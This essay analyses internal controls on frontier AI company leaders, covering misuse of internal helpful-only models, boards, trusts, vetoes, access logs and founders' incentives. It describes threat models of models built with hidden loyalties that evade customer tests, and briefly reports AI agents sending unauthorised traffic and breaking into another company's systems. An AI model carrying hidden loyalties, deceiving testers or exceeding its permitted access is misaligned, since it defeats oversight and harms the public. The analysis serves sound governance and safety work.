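# Incentives for AI companies to adopt or resist internal controls on their leaders

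## What are internal controls on an AI company's leaders, and what would they prevent?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of executives at each company decide what it builds, who can use it and when. An internal control on leadership is a rule, vote or technical lock inside such a company that its top executives cannot override on their own. It is meant to stop leadership misuse, which is when a company's top executives use its AI models for power or gain they have no right to.

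AI companies have many rules for their staff, such as access lists and code review, but these rules may not bind the chief executive. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in August 2025 that he thinks few effective checks on these chief executives exist in practice (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*).

### The models that only insiders use

A company has its newest model before anyone else does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The head start varies, and was roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities,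 from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, and even then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. GPT-5 went through at least three weeks of outside testing before release, and internal use may have started earlier.

Delaney and colleagues think the gap has probably shortened since GPT-4. They also think it could widen again, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot have it. A gap of a few weeks would matter more if AI systems took over most of that research and each month brought larger advances.

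Insiders also get versions of the models with fewer safeguards. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, but "helpful-only" versions lack those protections. A helpful-only version can have a legitimate use. Anthropic used one of Mythos Preview in a trial of how far the model could help people with virology protocols, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The same version would be just as useful to an insider with a bad purpose. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that current external assurance largely misses the risks of using models internally before release.

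### Three routes to misuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what a leader could do with such models. It examines how one person or a small group could seize control of a state using AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The paper starts from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse orders or leak plans. AI could remove that dependence in three ways.

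One risk is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey a single leader. This could happen in a company almost by default. As AI takes over research jobs, the people who might have objected to an order leave, and the systems that replace them do what the chief executive asks.

Another danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI model to serve a particular person's interests. Davidson and colleagues describe how it might spread. A chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which then build it into their successors. Eventually a customer such as the military receives a model that has the loyalty and has learned to pass the customer's tests. The chief executive could be the only human who knows.

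The last route is exclusive access, which requires no tampering with the model. The leader pursues private goals using AI capabilities that nobody else has, perhaps running on a large share of the company's computers. Exclusive access also makes the other two routes easier, since a leader with the best AI research tools could plant a loyalty that auditors with weaker tools would miss.

Much of this is reasoning about how it could happen, illustrated with invented scenarios, and it includes no case of a company leader doing it. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged such deception basic and easy to discover. Davidson also told Filan that if a company keeps a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, someone could run a newly invented test on them five years later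 and expose the scheme. Records of the training data could expose it too. Filan added that a leader who manages to build a model with hidden aims ought to worry that it also has hidden aims the leader did not choose. Davidson thought the company's own tests might settle that worry, but agreed that a leader who took it seriously would hesitate to spread the model quickly. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by a government or a company, at 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

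Exclusive access faces fewer of these obstacles, because an AI company has it from the day a model finishes training. Leaders can also use it for aims far smaller than a coup. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely power-seeker starts out wanting only a moderate amount of power. Controls on leaders are probably better planned around these smaller abuses than around a coup.

None of this implies that anyone at an AI company is plotting anything, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies as a risk in their own right, ranked below the Chinese Communist Party and other governments. He wrote that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is "unlikely to be up to the task". He thought companies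 might make public commitments, including one against single individuals using large amounts of computing power unaccountably. The question of what incentives would lead a company to accept and keep such a limit arises whatever the character of the people now in charge.

### Removal, veto and access

Controls on a leader work at three layers, depending on what they allow other people to do.

The top layer of control is the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which is why Davidson and colleagues want strong, independent boards. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors. A chief executive with enough votes to replace the directors has little to fear from them, so this control depends on how votes are distributed, which varies a good deal between companies.

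The next control down is a veto, which requires someone besides the leader to agree before the company releases a model or puts it to a new use. A veto over launches alone doesn't cover models that the company uses only internally, so Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to oversee internal deployment, a board and a working team. These would enforce written policies on who may use which system and under what conditions.

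The access layer governs what a person can do at a keyboard. Davidson and colleagues have a long list of measures for it:

- Staff reach models without safeguards only through an interface that logs every use, or the company avoids making such models at all.
- Two-person authorisation applies to sensitive actions, so that a second, independent person must approve them.
- Different teams control different stages of development, and several people review all the code.
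- Someone takes a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and stores it in several safe places, so that later tampering shows up.
- The model itself refuses to help anyone get round the company's security or plant a secret loyalty, and it may alert independent people to a request for help with a coup.

They add that this security has to hold against the most senior executives, which is hard to achieve.

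### One request, followed through the layers

Suppose a regulator opens an investigation into an AI company, and the chief executive wants to use the company's newest internal model to probe the regulator's computer systems for weaknesses and collect embarrassing material on its officials. The chief executive asks the head of infrastructure for a helpful-only copy of the model with the logs switched off, claiming that a court might one day order the company to hand the logs over. Davidson and colleagues expect a chief executive to justify unmonitored access by citing legal liability or personal productivity.

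The head of infrastructure should not be able to grant an access request alone. Two-person authorisation prevents this only if the second person can refuse without losing their job. If the chief executive picks the approver or can quickly replace them, the rule constrains engineers but nobody above them. No one person should be able to turn off the interface's logging either, and a copy of each log should be stored where the chief executive cannot delete it.

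Training a rule into the model might also help, though a helpful-only copy by definition lacks much of that training. Even an ordinary copy would have trouble recognising parts of the plan as misuse, because summarising officials' public statements is normal lobbying work and defenders also search for software flaws. Davidson and colleagues point out that some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. To catch it, someone has to read the logs afterwards and know the user's role.

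The veto layer would work only if the request counted as a decision that requires consent. A committee that meets only to approve launches would never hear of it. The company's policy would need to state that creating an unlogged copy, or running a model without its usual safeguards for a new purpose, counts as a deployment that requires consent. It would also have to cover exceptions and changes to the policy itself. Otherwise the chief executive could avoid the veto by changing which decisions require consent.

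Before directors could remove a chief executive for misusing a model, they would have to find out about the misuse from a log, a refused approval or an employee. They would then need enough votes and the will to act, perhaps while the chief executive controlled most of the information they received. This takes time, and the model may have finished its work by then.

Technical controls and board oversight depend on each other. Access controls produce the evidence a board needs to act, and without them the board may learn of misuse from a newspaper. A board that can actually dismiss the chief executive protects a security officer who refuses the executive. Without such a board, the staff who run the technical controls are left working for the person those controls are meant to stop.

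### Binding and advisory controls

A control is binding if it can stop the leader from acting, and advisory if the leader can hear the objection and go ahead anyway. For example, a safety committee that can only send the chief executive a worried memo is advisory, as is an ethics adviser whose consent is customary but not required. A lock that opens only with a second person's key is binding, provided the chief executive cannot obtain both keys.

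In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They count the power to stop a system from inside the company as control, but not warning, auditing or recommending a halt. Their argument rests on institutional design and analogies from other industries, so it cannot show that a binding control would work at an AI company. But their caution that a stop nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact" applies directly. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

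Logs fall between the two kinds. A log doesn't stop anything by itself, but it can let a board use a power it otherwise has only in theory. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that records of decisions require people to explain themselves but change nothing unless someone can impose a consequence.

Even a binding control may not last. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they still expect the safeguards to reduce the risk. Some, such as contract terms with a government, need another party's agreement to change. Removing others would be conspicuous, and many people who would abuse power if nothing stood in their way would not dismantle a safeguard to do it. That last reason is a guess about human behaviour, though a reasonable one. It suggests that a control can be worth having even if a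 determined chief executive could quickly defeat it.

### Three tests for outside pressure

Companies adopt controls when someone pushes hard enough for them. That could be an investor, an insurer, a court, a regulator, a customer or an employee with other job offers. Three tests help judge whether pressure from any of them could bind a leader.

*Can the party see the leader's conduct?* An insurer that receives a yearly questionnaire will not learn of a single unlogged session by the leader. Conduct can be hard to detect even from inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Nobody had a career reason to ignore the agents' conduct, as employees might with a leader's.

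*Does it lose if the leader misuses the models?* The regulator in the example does. A shareholder might not, if the misuse succeeds and the share price rises. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the person in control to have "something to lose", but they mean a penalty for failing to step in. A party can be harmed by the misuse without facing that penalty, and vice versa.

One test of an internal control is whether it works without the leader's consent. If the chief executive can end a contract, withhold documents or dismiss an objector, the pressure on them lasts only as long as they tolerate it.

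Outside evaluators are the newest kind of scrutiny, and they can meet some of the tests without meeting others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases of independent evaluators working inside AI companies. In March 2026, one person from METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

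Amodei then promised evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment to employee-like access. In arguing for this access, Amodei acknowledged that with the existing risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

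Such evaluators would see far more than any outsider has before. But Charnock and colleagues recommend that they start with the monitoring of AI agents, the agents' permissions and the alignment of the models. That list doesn't include the chief executive's own sessions, although a check of the monitoring might reveal a gap in the logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a common fund to pay evaluators, because what evaluators lose if they miss something depends on who pays them. Evaluators would also have too little power to act. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposals, they could not switch anything off. They could publish what they find and take serious concerns to the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the company's directors.

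## What limits on their leaders have AI companies accepted so far?

Anthropic's limits on its leaders are the easiest to examine, because the company had to describe them to investors before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Most of these limits concern who chooses the directors, and so who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement, which it agreed with California's attorney general. Meta's chief executive has enough votes to replace any director who objects to him. Much less is public about these companies' lower-level controls, such as who may use an internal model and who reads the logs.

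### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the people it affects. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, the company describes five classes of share:

- **Class T** is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. With it the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, but they have no vote on general shareholder matters.
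- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company the seven co-founders own, the Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders, who can vote with it only on certain limited matters.
- **Class A** is the share the public can buy, with one vote each.
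- **Class N** has the same financial rights as Class A but almost no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

The first three classes carry no financial rights. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven co-founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and have more than half of the general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would not change the Class F vote.

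No founder controls the Class F share alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive?

Anthropic's board decides whether to dismiss the company's leaders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three.

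Anthropic's trust can bring about the chief executive's dismissal without his consent, which makes it a binding control, at least in law. If the trustees believed that Dario Amodei had misused a model, they could not dismiss him themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three. If one of the four refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone else. The Class F share gives the founders no vote on those four seats.

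That assumes the trust has filled its seats, and for much of 2026 it had not. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 14 April that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the four appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, ending the majority, and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

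A motion to dismiss the chief executive would have failed on a three-three vote. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties except where he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would have in a vote on his own job. The trustees could have restored their majority by electing a fourth director. That would have been easier before a crisis than during one, when finding someone willing to join a board in order to dismiss its best-known member could take too long.

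Some of the board's other arrangements favour the founders. Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a controlled company, meaning that one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such companies don't need an independent nominating committee, which normally proposes board candidates. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. However, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, got their board seats through the trust.

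Public benefit status also helps the directors by giving them more discretion. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites a July 2026 ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance it against other interests. Anthropic's directors could therefore defend dismissing a commercially successful chief executive even if the share price fell. They could equally use that discretion to keep him.

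Much then depends on who the trustees are. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms. In October the four sitting trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

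Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be less of a weakness when dealing with misuse by leaders, because judging whether an executive broke the company's rules takes less technical knowledge than judging whether a model is dangerous. The trustees would still need someone to bring them the evidence.

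### Who could overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to change the trust or its rights under the original design. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. As a failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper's argument that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust altogether.

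The details were hard to check. loops found no such override in the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026. Under that charter, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other share classes. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the prospectus, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), likewise described a trust that could block major decisions under terms nobody outside had seen.

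The listing appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now do so together. Outside investors cannot win a general vote without the founders, because the Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. If the employees must agree, the founders cannot abolish the trust alone either. This fits Stokel-Walker's report that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

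Suppose the trust's four directors vote Amodei out. He then needs the support of a majority of the founders, which means three others if all seven are still in the Founder LLC, and one of the founders is his sister. He also needs enough employees to vote their Class E shares for him. If he gets both, the trust loses. If the founders split, he has a harder time, because the Class F votes would normally follow those of ordinary investors, who might not want him back.

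The employees thus hold something close to a casting vote. They know more about the chief executive's conduct than any investor does, but they also work for him, and much of their wealth may depend on the company's success. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt helped to return him within days. Anthropic's trust looks like a strong check on a chief executive if he has lost his colleagues' confidence, but a much weaker one if they still admire him. They could easily still admire a leader who had misused a model in secret.

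The balance will shift as the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will slow shareholders' efforts to replace the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL notes that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if the trust's share ended up with someone with no commitment to the company's mission.

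### OpenAI's Foundation and its power to halt a release

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. In a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation would keep the authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. So if the commercial board refused to dismiss Altman for misusing a model, the Foundation could replace the whole board with people who would. Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove only four of Anthropic's seven directors.

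Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so in practice they would be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at Loyola Law School, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mostly have handed out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

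There are two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer, so he can see how that board works. Both can hear a complaint about the chief executive without having approved the business decisions behind it. They can raise concerns, but they would need the support of other directors to dismiss anyone.

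Under the memorandum, Kolter's committee can require changes to safety procedures, up to and including halting the release of a model that already meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. The chief executive cannot override this veto. But it covers only releases, so it would not stop a chief executive from using an internal model against a regulator unless the committee treated the company's rules on internal use as safety procedures, which it arguably should.

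Unlike Anthropic's trust, the agreement with the attorney general has an official outside the company as a party, so Altman cannot undo it by winning over the founders, the staff or the board. He could still ask for different terms. One commentator told Fortune that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal should the structure make it hard to list its shares at a reasonable valuation. How much the agreement binds OpenAI's leaders will depend on how those officials respond to such requests.

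### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Nobody has comparable power over Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. He holds a majority of the votes with a much smaller part of the stock because his shares carry extra votes. The directors could in principle dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote them out and have a new board reinstate him, so their objections are in effect advisory.

Elon Musk also has shares with extra votes in SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI before filing its own prospectus in June 2026. The more of the votes for directors he controls, the closer his position is to Zuckerberg's.

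At Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at the end of 2024 through shares with ten votes each. Neither was chief executive, so they could remove the person running the company. The same votes would protect Page or Brin if either of them misused a model.

Shares like these, which give some holders more votes than their financial stake would, are common in the industry. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's Class F share is another example, but the company differs from the others in that its founders' voting power does not extend to the trust's four seats, and most of the founders have to agree on how to use it.

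### Who signs off a release?

Below the board, the chief executive usually decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or his designee makes the final judgment on whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee is the only body in this chain that could stop a release they approve.

Anthropic's procedure is less clear. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what a model can do, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer were to decide whether safeguards were sufficient and then inform the board and the trust. The officer at the time was Jared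 Kaplan, a co-founder. Requiring two people to approve is a better check than requiring one, but he and the chief executive are both among the seven people who now share the Class F vote.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of restraint is its record. In a passage Gadinis quotes from their letter at the front of the prospectus, the founders recall holding back their most capable model until safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The sacrifice was real, but it came from a decision by the company's leaders about everyone else's access. Delaying release protects outsiders from the model, but it also lengthens the period in which only insiders and a few partners can use it. This is a reason to want firmer internal rules during the wait, though not to release dangerous models early.

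### Orders that a model should refuse

A company can also try to train its models to refuse improper orders from its own leaders. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for the company. If the training works, an ordinary copy of Claude should refuse to help an executive intimidate a regulator, as long as it can tell what the executive is doing.

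The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models for general use. It does not cover a helpful-only copy, which is what an executive planning misuse would want. Anthropic also writes the constitution and trains the model on it. When views about safety conflict, the constitution gives final authority to the company's official decision-making processes. This denies authority to an executive who bypasses those processes, but it protects less against one who controls them. Anthropic writes that it has internal mechanisms to stop its official processes from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and that it wants to make these mechanisms easier for outsiders to trust.

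OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions ranked OpenAI's rules above the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above those of users, so customers could not override OpenAI's rules by instructing the model to ignore them. But this ranking offers little protection when the people who write OpenAI's rules misuse the model.

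### Access, logs and outside evaluators

The measures that would matter most in the first section's example are the least visible to the public. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people. This makes a model harder to steal, but a chief executive would need only an ordinary login to the newest internal version. The announcement did not specify whether the rule binds the chief executive or who could grant an exception. None of the arrangements described above includes a public commitment to log executives' sessions and keep the logs out of their reach.

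Monitoring appears to be incomplete for everyone. Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring does not cover all its deployments, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis considers monitoring Anthropic's weak point, and thinks the company is much better at writing rules and explaining how it applies them. He reasons that people who run companies often suppress failures. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did.

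The main response so far came in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman each promised to admit outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, but thinks its other proposals for pacing AI development would be useful only if the whole industry joined in. Anthropic's readiness to go first on evaluators is encouraging, because its rivals could take a long time to act.

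Executives who grant evaluators access can later narrow it unless a contract or law guarantees it, and they would have the strongest motive to do so when there was a problem to find. Evaluators would constrain a leader more if the terms of access covered executives' own use of the models and only the trust or the Foundation could end the access.

The table sorts these arrangements by whether they can stop the person at the top.

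| Company | Binding | Advisory | Undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects and removes four of seven directors, who can dismiss the chief executive; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Embedded evaluators; the trustees' advice | Who has the final say on a release; whether access limits and logs apply to executives |
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints and removes every director; its safety committee can halt a release | Safety Advisory Group; embedded evaluators; Christiano's observer seat | Whether the committee's veto reaches internal use; whether access limits and logs apply to executives |
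| Meta | None through the board, since Zuckerberg has most of the votes | The board's objections to Zuckerberg | Whether access limits and logs apply to executives |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin can replace the board, and so the chief executive | The board's objections to Page and Brin | Whether access limits and logs apply to executives or the founders |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Depends on how far Musk's extra votes let him choose the directors | The board's objections, if he can replace its members | Whether access limits and logs apply to executives |

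## Why would a founder in control agree to be limited?

A founder may accept limits to get a better price when selling shares. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers an owner who runs a company and sells part of it. The new shareholders then bear part of the cost of anything the owner takes from the company for personal benefit, so the owner takes more. Buyers expect this and pay less for the shares. If they judge the risk correctly, the owner bears the whole fall in the company's value, and can therefore gain by accepting limits before the sale.

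Most of Jensen and Meckling's examples of what an owner might take are comforts, such as a well-furnished office or "a larger than optimal computer to play with". The same reasoning applies to a founder who runs a private venture on the company's AI models.

### When limits pay

Suppose a company is worth 90 if its founder refuses binding limits and 100, after the cost of the limits, if the founder accepts them. The founder owns all of it and wants to sell 40%. The founder values the freedom to take things from the company at 8.

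| | No limits | Limits agreed before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay for 40% | 36 | 40 |
| The founder's remaining 60% is worth | 54 | 60 |
| Value to the founder of what limits would forbid | 8 | 0 |
| Founder's total | 98 | 100 |

The founder in the table is 2 better off accepting limits. A founder gains from accepting them whenever the freedom given up is worth less than 10 to them, so one who valued it at 12 would refuse. The founder in the table would also refuse if the limits slowed the company's work enough to take another 3 off its value.

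Timing also matters, because a founder who has already sold some shares gains less from accepting limits. The limits would still raise the company's value by 10, but the founder's remaining shares would gain only 6, less than the 8 the founder would give up. The other shareholders would gain 4 and could in principle pay the founder to agree, but thousands of them would have to organise.

A founder with a tenth of the shares, roughly what Anthropic's seven co-founders hold between them, would gain only 1. On this argument, the best time to limit a founder is before the first large sale of shares, and a stock-market listing is rather late.

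### What the price leaves out

Jensen and Meckling assume that outside owners care only about their own wealth. Under that assumption, harm to people who own no shares doesn't lower the price outside owners will pay for shares, unless a court, regulator or customer makes the company pay for the harm.

The example can include such a harm. Without limits, the founder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing a model in a way that costs the public 5,000, or fifty times the value of the company. The expected harm is 5. Buyers still offer 36 without limits and 40 with them. A founder who values the freedom at 12 still refuses limits, because the founder's total is 102 without them and 100 with them. Subtracting the public's expected loss lowers the total without limits to 97, so people as a whole would be better off with limits.

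The incentive is weaker still for a control that protects only outsiders. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a lock on executives' access to models without safeguards would cost it 1 and save its investors nothing. The founder would lose money by installing the lock, even if it spared the public an expected loss of 5.

The share price gives founders a reason to accept controls against theft from investors, but much less reason to accept controls against misuse of models to harm everyone else. Jensen and Meckling's examples of limits include audited accounts and a bond against the manager's misconduct, and investors would pay more for shares in a company with those. They have no comparable reason to pay more for shares in a company that audits the chief executive's sessions with an internal model.

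### Why founders resist

Jensen and Meckling left the value of control, meaning the right to hire and fire the manager, to a later paper. Control may be most of what the founder of an AI company stands to lose by accepting limits. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2004) found in *Incentives vs. Control* that communications firms were five of the ten largest American companies with unequal voting shares in 2001. They cite an earlier explanation that owning a media company brings rewards other than money that founders want to keep. Running a company that might build the most powerful technology in the world presumably brings more of these rewards, and a billionaire may not mind accepting a lower share price to keep them.

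Other founders trust their own judgment and may expect a board to block good decisions by mistake. Jensen and Meckling count this as a cost, since limits that keep a manager from doing harm can also prevent the manager from taking a profitable opportunity. This concern may deter even an honest founder, who in theory has the best reason to accept limits, because they forbid only things the founder never meant to do and buyers will pay more for the assurance.

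A limit also gives power to whoever enforces it. A founder may think investors would use that power to rush products out, or that a government would use it to take over the technology. A founder who believes this can refuse limits without wanting to abuse the models.

Fear of dismissal is another reason for founders to resist limits. Elon Musk, asking for more control of Tesla, objected to the prospect of "building a robot army here and then being ousted" because two firms that advise large investors how to vote had recommended it. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, quote the remark as a sign of how high the stakes have become. An outsider might see the robot army as a good reason to keep the power to dismiss him.

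### The 2017 argument over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued about how much control one founder should have while the company still had little to control. In 2017 they concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than a non-profit could raise. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk, a co-founder who was then funding OpenAI, demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive in a new for-profit company. OpenAI also says he withheld funding during the talks.

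Two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected to the proposed structure in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They warned that it could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does better than humans. Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation showed how much it mattered to him.

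Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces more of the exchange. Musk had argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter more than any individual. They also noted Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

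They also had doubts about Sam Altman. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments and asked how AGI connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. After Musk's terms failed, he left and Altman became chief executive, but rejecting Musk's bid for control did not by itself limit Altman's power.

The emails are good evidence that the founders saw the problem early, but weaker evidence of each founder's motives. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and chose what to publish in its own defence. In a filing that OpenAI disputes, Musk's side cites Brockman's private diary to argue that the co-founders secretly had other plans.

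### Agreeing before anyone is in charge

Apart from any effect on the share price, founders have a reason to accept limits if they don't know which of them will end up in charge. Suppose there are four founders, each equally likely to win control. Unchecked control is worth 12 to the winner and leaves each of the others 5 worse off. Without limits, each founder can expect to lose 0.75 (a quarter of 12 minus three quarters of 5), so all four should vote for limits.

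A founder who thinks the chance of winning is above about 29% does better by refusing limits, and Musk was asking for the top job and most of the shares. Founders of AI companies may also overrate their chances, which would make such agreements rarer than if they judged their odds accurately.

Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong safeguards while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. But an agreement among founders covers only the people who made it. Anthropic's co-founders have some protection from one another because they need a majority to cast their Class F vote. This rule protects the public less if most of the founders want the same thing.

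### What happens when founders keep the votes

Companies with unequal voting shares offer some evidence about leaders who refuse the most familiar limit, a shareholder vote that could replace them. Adams and Ferreira report that such companies made up about 10% of American listings in 2000 and 35% in 2025. They review a study by Aggarwal and colleagues of nearly 6,000 listings from 1994 to 2019, which attributes the rise to founders' bargaining power. When private funding is plentiful, founders can hold out for more votes.

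The founders of leading AI companies are in about as strong a position as founders have ever been. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in June 2026, although Musk has more than 80% of the votes and about 42% of the financial stake. Adams and Ferreira quote an investor who told Bloomberg they were "willing to overpay" to be part of it. The buyers in Jensen and Meckling's model, who care only about wealth, would not overpay.

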